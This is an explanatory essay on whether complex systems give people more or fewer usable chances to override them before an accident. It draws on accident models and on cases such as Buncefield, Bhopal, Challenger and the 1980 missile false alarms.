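# Does System Complexity Add or Remove Opportunities for Human Override Before an Accident?

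## What counts as an opportunity for human override?

An override is a human action that stops, reverses, replaces or refuses what a system is doing or about to do. Designers of hazardous technology usually provide a way to do this. For example, a reactor has a shutdown button, and a pilot can disconnect the autopilot. After a disaster, investigators often find several moments when an override would have prevented it. Accident researchers have long disagreed about whether a more complex system gives people more of these moments or fewer, and they do not always mean the same thing by "complex" or "moment".

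### A tank overfills

A depot stores a flammable solvent in a steel tank 20 metres high, with room for 10,000 cubic metres. One night a pipeline delivers 5,000 cubic metres at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises four centimetres a minute. A gauge measures the level and sends the reading to a screen in the control room. Two alarms, "high" and "high-high", each sound when the reading passes a set height. The operator on shift has to stop the delivery when the level reaches 19.52 metres.

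| Time | True level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 9.52 m | The delivery begins. |
| 01:00 | 16.72 m | The gauge sticks. The screen goes on showing 16.72 m. |
| 02:10 | 19.52 m | The delivery should end. The operator sees 16.72 m, assumes the flow is slow and lets it run. |
| 02:15 | 19.72 m | The "high" alarm should sound. It works from the stuck gauge and stays silent. |
| 02:20 | 19.92 m | The "high-high" alarm stays silent for the same reason. |
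| 02:22 | 20.00 m | Solvent spills over the top and starts to evaporate. |
| 02:45 | 20.00 m | The vapour reaches a running lorry engine and explodes. |

The gauge had already stuck several times that autumn. Two years earlier, a manager had turned down a proposal for a second level switch, separate from the gauge, that would have closed the inlet valve automatically. That decision left a latent failure, a flaw that stays hidden until other events expose it.

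The invented tank's size, filling rate and alarm heights follow worked examples in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published this guidance after a tank was overfilled at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, in December 2005. Most of what goes wrong with the invented tank has a real counterpart in *Buncefield*, the official account of that accident. It was published by the COMAH Competent Authority, the joint body that regulates major accident hazards in England and Wales.

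### The forms an override can take

An intervention point is a place in the sequence leading to an accident where a human action could change the outcome. The tank has many, of quite different kinds. The manager could have approved the second switch two years before. That evening, the shift supervisor could have refused permission for the delivery, given the gauge's record. After 01:00, a technician could have freed the gauge while the tank went on filling. Supervisors at Buncefield sometimes freed a stuck gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. The operator could have stopped the delivery, or taken manual control by measuring the level by hand and diverting the rest of the solvent into a neighbouring tank.

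Definitions of human override vary in breadth. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) limits "intervention" to temporary changes after which the automated process resumes. Examples include a driver pausing a self-parking car while preschoolers walk past, and a plant operator rejecting one automated warning about a pump or raising the warning threshold for a while. The definition excludes emergency shutdowns and lasting reconfigurations of the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of actions, including correcting a single output, halting a process, escalating a decision and redesigning the system. It also distinguishes "real-time" oversight of individual outputs from "systemic" oversight that works over days or weeks.

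The wider usage is better for accidents because the manager's refusal is as much a part of the explosion's history as anything the operator did at 02:10. But anyone who goes back far enough through old design meetings can find many intervention points behind any accident, so a count of them means little unless its author says where it starts.

Engineers at process plants commonly use "override" to mean disabling a protective device, and HSE uses the word in this sense when it advises against overrides during tank filling. Disabling a device is also a human action that fits the definition above, so an override as defined here does not necessarily make anyone safer.

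### Nominal and usable opportunities

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson observes in *Safety III* (2020) that many designers and engineering standards assume human operators will be able to detect errors and failures and fix them. Such an assumption creates a nominal opportunity, which is an intervention point that exists in the design or procedures, whether or not anyone could use it. An opportunity is usable if someone has a signal that something is wrong, understands the problem adequately, and has the means, authority and enough time to act.

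HSE applies much the same test to safeguards on fuel tanks. A protective layer needs ways to detect the approaching danger, determine what to do, and act effectively in time. If any of these elements is missing, a risk assessor may not count the safeguard as a layer.

The tank as described lacked a working signal. Both of its alarms took their reading from the stuck gauge, so neither provided a chance to stop the delivery. At Buncefield, the display froze at 03:05 while Tank 912 continued to fill, and none of the three alarms that depended on that reading could sound. A separate high-level switch should have raised its own alarm and closed the valves, but it was inoperable because its installers had left off a padlock that held its test lever in the working position. They seem to have taken the padlock for an anti-tampering device. Petrol began to spill at 05:37. People can also miss a signal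 when there are too many others. Before an accident at the Milford Haven refinery, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours.

Suppose instead that the "high" alarm works and sounds at 02:15, but the operator believes the pipeline is feeding the tank next door and blames the alarm on a gauge that has been unreliable all autumn. The operator has the signal but does not understand what it means. The COMAH Competent Authority found evidence that the Buncefield supervisors were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank. Two large batches of unleaded fuel were arriving at once, the handover between shifts had been poor, and the single screen could show only one tank in full at a time. The window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

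Even an operator who understands the situation correctly cannot override the system with a stop button that was never connected. Buncefield had this problem too. The screen showed an emergency stop that the installers had never fitted into the system, and a number of the supervisors did not know this. They could shut one of the three incoming pipelines from the control room. For the other two, an emergency shutdown required a telephone call to another terminal, a manual call point on the neighbouring company's site, or the high-level switch that had already failed.

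An operator can have a working stop button but no authority to press it, for example when only a duty manager may halt the pipeline and that manager is at home asleep. HSE therefore urges caution about counting an alarm as a safeguard if the operator may have to consult a supervisor before acting on it.

The last condition is enough time to act. Suppose the operator has everything described so far, except that the only working valve is a handwheel on the far side of the depot. HSE breaks a response to an alarm into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting, and all four must finish before the process passes "beyond the point of no return". The overflow comes seven minutes after the "high" alarm. If the operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, three to diagnose and decide, and six to walk over and close the valve, the response takes ten. The time margin is the time available before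 harm becomes unavoidable minus the time people need, which here is minus three minutes. If the operator had begun the same response at 02:10, there would have been two minutes to spare.

That margin also depends on the rate of flow, which may change without warning. Shortly before the Buncefield explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors. At the higher rate, a gap below the rim that would have taken ten minutes to fill takes about six.

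What counts as an opportunity also depends on which harm the override is meant to prevent. The invented tank explodes 23 minutes after it overflows. HSE cautions that in still air a large vapour cloud may persist and remain explosive for some time after the flow has stopped, so an operator who closes the valve at 02:30 stops the spill but may not prevent the explosion. At Buncefield, tanker drivers and passers-by noticed the cloud and alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the blast.

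The four conditions apply to slow decisions as well as to those made in the last few minutes. The Buncefield gauge stuck 14 times in the roughly three months before the accident. Supervisors recorded only some of these faults, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened, so the manager had weeks to act but no clear signal. One supervisor saw that the gauging system was becoming unreliable and asked for a back-up switch. That supervisor had the signal, the understanding and the time, but could only request the switch.

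Philosophical work on the oversight of AI systems has produced a similar list. Sterz and colleagues, quoted in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), hold that an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to means, and epistemic access covers signal and understanding. The other two describe the overseer's state of mind, and fitting intentions have no counterpart among the four conditions. An operator who sees the danger, understands it and could stop it in time has a usable opportunity, even if they choose not to act.

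That case is worth keeping separate because a better alarm would not help, but the distinction is not always clear. Buncefield staff understood that two of the pipelines took priority, since slowing or stopping them might lead to a financial penalty for the site operator. It is hard to say whether a supervisor in that position lacks the will or the authority to stop a delivery.

A usable opportunity for override can still fail. For an ordinary alarm that relies on an operator's response, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a risk reduction of at most a factor of ten, even when the sensor, alarm, operator and valve are all in place. A safety assessment therefore has to assume that this arrangement will fail at least one time in ten.

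### Four things called complexity

The term "complexity" is just as ambiguous. People call a system complex when it has many parts, when its parts affect one another in obscure ways, when trouble spreads through it quickly, or when machines do most of the work. These properties often occur together in modern plants, but they may have different effects on a person trying to step in.

The simplest form of complexity is the number of parts. If a depot with one tank builds nine more, each with its own pipe, gauge and valve, it has ten times the equipment, but an operator who understands one tank still understands them all.

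The sociologist Charles Perrow uses the term "interactive complexity" for the capacity of a system's parts to interact in ways that are unplanned and hard to see or understand. In the complex settings described in *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of a given action. Suppose the depot joins its ten tanks through a shared vent pipe and runs all the gauges through one computer. This adds few parts, but an overfull tank can now push solvent into its neighbour, and one software fault can freeze ten readings at once. Perrow calls the opposite of a complex system linear. An assembly line, the example in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, may have many parts, but a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. By contrast, a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier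 one is interactively complex.

Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so that a disturbance in one quickly affects others. The depot is tightly coupled if it cannot slow the pipeline and has no spare tank to divert into. Perrow's examples show that a system can have tight coupling without interactive complexity, or the reverse. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so engineers can understand a component failure and still be unable to keep it from spreading. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its many parts interact in surprising ways, but someone can usually find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision.

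The degree of automation is how much of the work of sensing, analysing, deciding and acting a machine does in place of a person. This scheme comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. A depot might only measure the tank's level automatically. It might add a program that predicts when the tank will be full, one that recommends when to stop filling, or a valve that closes without anyone's approval. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it, as when an operator has to monitor a valve that closes automatically.

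A single modification can push these properties in opposite directions. A buffer tank adds parts but loosens the coupling. Replacing ten separate displays with one computer removes parts but adds interactive complexity. The second level switch that the manager rejected would have increased automation but added very little interaction, because it had its own sensor and valve. Among real technologies, Perrow counts the jet engine as less complex than the piston engine it replaced, and notes that separation rules and narrow air routes loosened the coupling of air traffic control.

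One answer to the main question is that complexity adds opportunities for override, because complex systems have more instruments, safeguards and people, and so more places where someone can notice a fault and act. The rival answer is that complexity removes opportunities, because obscure interactions and fast-spreading disturbances leave people without the understanding and time to use the places that exist in principle.

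## How many intervention points does a disaster have?

Finding out whether complexity adds or removes intervention points requires counting them. The count depends on the accident model, a general account of how accidents happen, because the model guides what investigators look for. Four well-known models each give a different result for the overfilled tank.

### One tank, four models

The oldest model is Herbert Heinrich's, from 1931. Heinrich worked for the Travelers Insurance Company and, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, reviewed 75,000 cases of injury and illness. He concluded that an injury always comes at the end of a completed sequence of factors. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) lists five, which Heinrich pictured as a row of dominoes: ancestry and social environment, a fault in the worker, an unsafe act together with a physical hazard, the accident, and the injury.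 Removing one domino stops the ones after it from falling.

At the depot, the first domino might be a workplace that has grown used to a sticking gauge. The second is the operator's habit of explaining away odd readings, and the third is letting the delivery continue while the gauge is stuck. Removing any one of these would prevent the explosion, so the model gives three intervention points. It has no obvious place for the manager who rejected the second level switch, because the only personal fault among the dominoes is the operator's.

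Risk analysts often use an event tree instead. The tree starts from one initiating event and branches on whether each safeguard in turn works. Suppose it starts when the gauge sticks during the delivery. The operator might still stop the flow on time. If not, the "high" alarm might prompt someone to stop it, and if that fails, the "high-high" alarm might. If solvent spills, someone might get the lorry's engine switched off before the vapour reaches it. Any one of these would avoid the explosion, so the tree has four intervention points. But both alarms depend on the stuck gauge, so an analyst who knows this would remove them, leaving two.

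In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason pictures an organisation as five planes, one behind another: senior decision makers, line management, the condition of the equipment and workforce, the work itself, and the defences. He distinguishes latent failures from active failures, which are errors and violations, usually by front-line staff, that have an immediate effect. An accident happens when failures of both kinds line up and open a path through the defences.

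In the tank example, every plane has a failure. The manager rejected the switch, and the maintenance department left an unreliable gauge in service. The operator had come to expect odd readings and let the delivery run on. The two alarms that served as defences shared one gauge. That makes five intervention points, one per plane, or more if the analyst counts each failure within a plane separately.

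Reason holds that each cause of such an accident is necessary but not sufficient by itself. If so, every cause is an intervention point, because removing it would have prevented the accident. Most of these points are far from the control room. An American nuclear industry institute identified 387 root causes behind 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984. Reason concludes from its figures that people were responsible for at least 92% of the causes, but operators initiated only about 8%. Those percentages depend on what the institute's analysts counted as a root cause.

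Reason also expects complex, tightly coupled systems to contain more latent failures, and expects fewer to be enough for an accident in simpler systems, which have fewer defences. On this view, complexity increases the number of faults that someone could have corrected before an accident, whether or not anyone was in a position to find them.

The fourth model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson (2011) proposes in *Engineering a Safer World* as a replacement for event chains. In STAMP, safety is a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an institution, acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and relies on a model of what the process is doing. An accident happens when the controllers fail to enforce a safety constraint, such as keeping the solvent below the rim, and they can fail even if every component works as designed.

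The depot has at least four control loops. The operator controls the tank, the shift supervisor controls the operator's work, the manager controls the depot's equipment and staffing, and a regulator controls the company. The operator's loop lost its feedback at 01:00, when the gauge stuck. From then on the operator's model of the tank was wrong, so the operator never took the necessary action. If the manager did not hear about the earlier gauge faults, the manager's loop had also lost its feedback.

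These four loops can't be counted as four intervention points, because the operator could have closed the valve at any moment in the 82 minutes between the gauge sticking and the overflow. That opportunity was continuous, so STAMP gives no definite number. An analyst using STAMP asks whether each controller still has the feedback, understanding and means to keep the process safe, which is close to asking whether an opportunity is usable.

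### Leveson's objections to event chains

Leveson accepts that event chains work well for simple physical failures. For example, moisture corrodes a pressurised tank, the weakened metal bursts, and fragments injure someone nearby. An engineer can break the chain by coating the metal, making it thicker, lowering the pressure as the tank ages, fitting a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, or putting up screens to catch the fragments. Even here the chain omits influences such as the financial pressure that might lead a plant to keep an old tank at full pressure.

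Leveson argues that for larger systems, analysts make several choices that the facts do not settle, including where the chain of events starts. Analysts working backwards may stop at a familiar event, at the first one they think someone could correct, or at a politically acceptable cause. For example, after American fighters shot down US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, the official report included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the required radio frequency, which made them look partly responsible. But the American commander of the operation had earlier told helicopter crews not to switch, because of a different safety concern. Adding that order to the chain moves the intervention point from the pilots to their commander.

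Analysts also choose which events to include. In June 1972, a cargo door on a DC-10 airliner opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked only for a way to stop handlers forcing it shut. Investigators and a subcontractor's engineers had recommended changes to the aircraft's design. In March 1974, the same sequence caused a full DC-10 to crash near Paris, killing 346 people. The company's chain of events had left out the designers, who had the best chance of preventing the second accident.

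Even when analysts agree on the events, they can disagree about what connects them. Before an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilot asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations of how the pilot's request led to the wrong entry. Two concern the crew, who were in a hurry and did not check the entry. The others concern a mismatch between the chart and the computer, the computer's feedback, the airline's training, the chart publisher's failure to warn airlines, and the lack of an international standard. Depending on which explanations an analyst accepts, they could count anywhere from one to seven points between the same two events where someone could have intervened.

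Another objection to counting intervention points is that the count treats an action that prevents one accident as equal to one that prevents several. Leveson quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who thought that avoiding one "root cause" would often just leave another cause to trigger the accident later. If a technician had freed the tank's gauge at 01:10, there would have been no explosion that night, but the depot would still have had an unreliable gauge and two alarms that depended on it. The second switch would have prevented that explosion and probably others like it.

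### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning its outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He gave different groups of readers different endings. Readers tended to rate the ending they were given as more likely than did readers who were given none, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

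Accident investigators already know the outcome, so the operator's mistake looks obvious to them when a timeline of the tank's last hours shows the true level rising 2.8 metres while the reading stays at 16.72. But the operator saw only the reading, and a slow delivery was a reasonable explanation for it that night. *Accidents, Normal* gives a real example from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. Government safety inspectors declared the plant very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. Afterwards they returned, called it an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company.

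Hindsight bias inflates the count of usable opportunities more than the count of nominal ones. Knowing the outcome doesn't change whether an alarm or a valve was there, but it distorts judgements about whether somebody should have understood a signal at the time. Warnings written down before the accident are therefore better evidence than an investigator's later sense of what was obvious.

### Comparing counts within one model

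Counting can still be useful despite these objections, because even an arbitrary rule allows comparisons if the analyst keeps it fixed. Suppose every event tree for a fuel depot starts with a stuck gauge and includes only safeguards that can still work after that. If the depot has two such safeguards, it has two intervention points, and installing an alarm with its own sensor gives it a third. Two analysts could disagree about where the tree should start and still agree that the alarm adds one intervention point.

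The second level switch closes the valve automatically, so it would add a branch to the event tree and make the depot safer without giving a person another chance to act. Using event trees to count opportunities for override therefore requires separating the human branches from the automatic ones.

To show whether complexity adds or removes intervention points, a model must also give different counts for different systems. Heinrich's model has five dominoes for both a corner shop and a refinery, and Reason's diagram always has five planes, so neither count changes with complexity unless the analyst counts the failures inside each part. By contrast, an event tree gains branches as a plant adds safeguards, and a STAMP diagram gains control loops as more controllers become involved.

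This reply answers only part of Leveson's case. A fixed rule leaves out the same things every time, so two plants can have identical event trees even if one has just dismissed half its maintenance staff.

### Bhopal

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic gas, escaped from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Conservative estimates put the deaths at about 2,000, while *Accidents, Normal* gives 4,000 to 10,000. Leveson shows how the accident can be described as a chain of six events, of which only the first is a human action. A worker washed out some pipes without a slip blind, a disk that backs up the valves in case they leak. Water then got into an MIC tank, there was an explosion, a relief valve opened, the gas escaped, and the wind carried it into populated areas.

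Leveson's fuller account contains many more intervention points. To save money, the plant had turned off the refrigeration that should have kept the MIC below 5°C. The chemical was stored at nearly 20°C, so managers raised the temperature alarm threshold from 11°C to 20°C, and staff stopped logging the temperature. When workers first smelled gas on the night of the leak, they put off dealing with it until after a tea break. The plant's siren sounded 20 to 30 times a week for various purposes, so people could not tell a real alert from a routine one. That night, nobody turned it on until two hours after staff had detected the gas.

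Some of the plant's safeguards were only nominal opportunities, because they could not have stopped the release even if someone had used them properly. The scrubber, which was meant to neutralise escaping gas, was out of service, and the pressure that night was nearly two and a half times what it could handle. The gas left a stack 108 feet high, but the water curtain meant to knock it down reached only 40 to 50 feet. A simpler opportunity, warning residents, remained open much longer. Leveson writes that many lives, perhaps most, could have been saved if the plant had told residents to cover their faces with a wet cloth and close their eyes.

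Leveson also writes that an accident at Bhopal "was waiting to happen", as the inspectors in West Virginia concluded after the event. At Bhopal, though, there is evidence from before the disaster. Two years earlier, a Union Carbide audit had reported leaking valves, filter cleaning without slip blinds, faulty pressure gauges and a dead alarm at the flare tower, and had recommended a stronger water curtain. The plant made none of the recommended changes. A year before the disaster, the engineer in charge of the MIC unit resigned over falling safety standards. People gave these warnings at the time, so they are not a product of hindsight, though in hindsight they may look more urgent than they seemed then among all the others.

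### Disasters that people prevented and disasters that luck prevented

Perrow instead concludes from Bhopal that catastrophes are hard to produce. According to *Accidents, Normal*, hundreds of chemical plants have had the potential for such a disaster for decades, but it has happened only once. A catastrophe requires a large quantity of toxic or explosive material, and the right wind or a spark. It also requires a poor emergency response and people living nearby who have no warning, don't know the danger, and live in homes that don't keep the gas out. If any of these is absent, the accident may stay small.

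The same entry reports that the US government counted 17 releases with Bhopal's catastrophic potential in 20 years. Senator David Durenberger (1991) explains in *Air Toxics* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took 29 accidental releases with a high potential for harm and compared them with Bhopal on toxicity and quantity alone. By that measure, 17 could have done more damage than Bhopal, and all 29 could have done at least half as much. Yet the worst outcomes that Durenberger mentions are 650 injuries in one release and five deaths in another. The 20-year period given in *Accidents, Normal* is less certain than the count, because the EPA database that Durenberger describes covers only 1982 to 1986.

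Durenberger attributes the low toll from these 17 releases mainly to the location of the plants, the climate and the operating conditions at the time, so the releases should not all be counted as successful overrides. The weather is luck, but location is harder to classify, since a company may have chosen a remote site for safety or because the land was cheap. *Accidents, Normal* has clearer examples of both luck and intervention. The explosion that devastated the Flixborough chemical plant in England in 1974 happened on a Saturday, when few workers were there. When the Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976, a few hours' warning gave people time to leave, and only a few died.

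The DC-10 over Windsor survived because of both its pilot's skill and its light load. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, had worried about this kind of accident and had taught himself to fly the aircraft using only its engines. A heavier load would probably have done more damage to the control cables, and then his skill might not have been enough. An analyst who credits the rescue entirely to McCormick will overestimate what other crews could do in a similar accident.

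Successful interventions are also less likely to be counted, because a count based only on disasters leaves them out. *Accidents, Normal* points out that investigators who find two conditions at the site of an accident will blame them, but nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Some of those plants may have been lucky, and in others someone may have intervened.

### Early points in large organisations

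Large organisations add intervention points long before an accident, because many people handle each design or task and any of them could object. But they also divide up the knowledge that would give someone a reason to object. At Bhopal, the worker who washed the pipes knew that the valves leaked, but inserting the slip blind, a disk that blocks the pipe, was the maintenance department's job. The slip blind was not on the maintenance sheet, and the person responsible had not turned up for the shift. A supervisor should have overseen the washing, but the company had cut that post. One person in charge of the whole task might have seen that leaking valves and a missing slip blind were dangerous together.

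The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* followed a longer version of this pattern. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, where rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal. Cold rubber seals poorly, and the air temperature at launch was 2°C. In Reason's terms, the cold was a local trigger that exposed a latent failure. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated the accident and found chances to intervene going back to the 1970s.

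| When | Chance to intervene | Who saw the problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | Redesign the joint | Marshall engineers, after tests showed that it opened under pressure | Managers kept the design. |
| July 1985 onwards | Enforce a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage | Marshall's booster managers | Marshall waived the constraint six times in a row. Senior shuttle officials did not know it existed. |
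| August 1985 | Stop flights until engineers fixed the seals | Thiokol and Marshall staff, who briefed NASA headquarters | Flights continued. |
| Evening of 27 January 1986 | Refuse to recommend a launch in the cold | Thiokol engineers | Thiokol's managers overruled them. |
| Later that night | Postpone the launch | Marshall managers who had heard the engineers' objections | They did not tell the senior officials who made the final decision. |

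The commission thought the August briefing was detailed enough to require action before the next flight, so at least one of these opportunities seems to have been usable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan is more cautious about such judgements in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that each time a shuttle came back safely with slightly worse seal damage, engineers and managers widened their idea of what was acceptable, usually while following the agency's own rules. The same reports look like a series of ignored warnings to someone who reads them in order and already knows the outcome.

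On the evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the forecast by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest flight so far. That flight had also had the worst leakage of hot gas past a seal. Marshall's managers challenged the evidence. One weakness in it was that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol came back and recommended a launch.

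The managers at Thiokol had time to stop the launch, and they had the authority, since a senior Marshall official had said he would not go ahead against the contractor's recommendation. It is less clear that they understood the situation well enough, because the comparison they were arguing about concentrated on flights with damaged seals. When the commission later added the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or colder. The figures already existed that evening, but nobody on the call had put them together in this way.

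An event tree that began with the telephone call would contain several points where people could intervene, but one that began at ignition would contain none that could have saved the crew. Nobody can shut down a burning solid-fuel booster, and the shuttle had no means of escape during that part of the flight.

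## Why might complexity add opportunities?

People who run hazardous systems usually try to add chances for someone to intervene before an accident, which is one reason the systems become complex. Suppose the solvent depot adds an alarm with its own sensor, a vapour detector, a camera and a second operator on the night shift. It now has more equipment to maintain and more people to coordinate, but also several new ways for someone to discover that a tank is too full.

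### Cook's argument

The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that where failure has serious consequences, organisations build up layers of defence over time, including backup equipment, training, work rules and certification. A catastrophe then requires several small failures to combine. Cook holds that designed safety features stop most failures early, and that the people doing the work, such as nurses, pilots and plant operators, stop most of the rest.

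If Cook is right, people in complex systems prevent far more accidents than occur, often in undramatic ways. They shield vulnerable parts of the system, move resources to where they expect trouble, prepare ways to retreat, and watch for early signs that performance is changing. For example, a senior nurse who expects a difficult night might keep an intensive care bed free.

Cook's treatise contains no counts, so it cannot establish what share of failures practitioners block. Cook also thinks that complex systems always contain latent failures, and that the remedies organisations adopt after an accident usually make the system more complex and more tightly coupled. According to Cook, these changes allow more latent failures and make the next accident harder to detect and block. Cook's argument is therefore better evidence that complex systems often need people to intervene than that complexity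 makes intervening easier.

### How American officers checked missile warnings

The American missile warning system is one of the few hazardous systems with a published count of occasions when people evaluated an alarm and did not escalate it. After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a network in which satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars later tracked the missile itself. Because the satellites and radars detected different physical effects, something that fooled a satellite would not necessarily fool a radar.

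Four command posts assessed the data. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, did most of the analysis. Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska controlled the nuclear bombers. The other two posts were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four posts, and NORAD sent its own analysis to the other three. An officer at SAC could therefore see a submarine attack on two displays that received their data by separate routes.

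When the data looked ambiguous or threatening, officers at the four posts held a formal conference. If they could not rule out a threat, they moved to a higher level that involved more senior people.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | Deal with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches | 3,703 |
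| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | Decide whether there was a threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Determine the nature of the threat and help forces survive it | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Take the final step if the threat persisted | 0 |

Officers held about seven routine conferences a day, but many were not responses to alarms. Officers also held them when staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor and unusual readings were likely. The 147 conferences about possible threats, about two a week, are a better measure of how often people had to judge a warning. At least 143 of them did not lead to a higher-level conference.

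This looks much like Cook's description, with people blocking nearly every false warning at the first stage. Several more decisions stood between a warning and a retaliatory strike, so nobody can know how many of the 147 false warnings they blocked, if any, would have led to a strike if the duty officers had believed them.

The system also produced many of the warnings that its officers had to reject. Engineers had to make the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch, so the satellites also reacted to other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground. A cruder system would have given officers fewer false alarms to stop, but it might have missed a real attack.

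The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the experience made Odom wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

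The March 1980 conference followed a real missile launch. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told the adviser that the Soviet Union had launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and that one seemed to threaten an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, followed errors inside the warning system.

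### The alarm of 3 June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC indicated that two submarine-launched missiles were heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launches. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Later, a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

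Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the warning was false. Hart and Goldwater report three grounds for this:

- None of the satellites or radars had detected a missile.
- The warnings did not follow any logical sequence that officers would expect from a real launch.
- The command posts were receiving significantly different information. The number of missiles and the pattern of the attack both seemed to change at random.

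The system's complexity helped supply this evidence. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensors because the satellites and one of the radars had direct lines to them. If NORAD's analysis had been their only source, they could have questioned the false message on their screens only by telephone. They could compare screens only because several command posts were watching. In this case, the extra equipment and people gave officers a usable opportunity to reject the alarm.

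However, the false alarm also came from a safeguard. NORAD continuously sent a test message to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty circuit in the equipment that prepared messages for transmission replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The circuit cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). If the lines had carried no test message, or one that looked nothing like a warning, this fault could not have produced the alarm in the same way.

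NORAD's officers were best placed to correct the mistake, because they received data from every sensor and had the authority to withdraw a false warning. But they had no display of what NORAD was sending to the other posts, so they learned of this warning only when SAC telephoned.

Dismissing the alarm did not stop every response to it. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but such a conference also triggered protective measures. The US Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive.

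Hart and Goldwater defend the order to start the bombers' engines. The crews would have had only minutes to escape a real attack, and sending them on a nuclear mission would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. The senators conclude that the country was not close to nuclear war, because people had judged the situation correctly despite the machines' errors.

That reassurance applies only to American decisions. After the June alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond with their own. An unnamed official could not rule it out, and hoped that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. Starting the engines gave SAC's officers time to judge the warning, but it could also have triggered a warning that Soviet officers would have had to assess.

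Hart and Goldwater worried that officers might reject a real warning. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. The conference record does not show whether they could have, because none of the 147 possible threats was an attack. Even an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time.

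NORAD then installed a display of its outgoing messages, removed the missile count from its test message, and added a program to check that each message went out as intended. SAC changed its duty officer's instructions. Before June, the officer was to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. Under the new instructions, the officer was to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first under most conditions.

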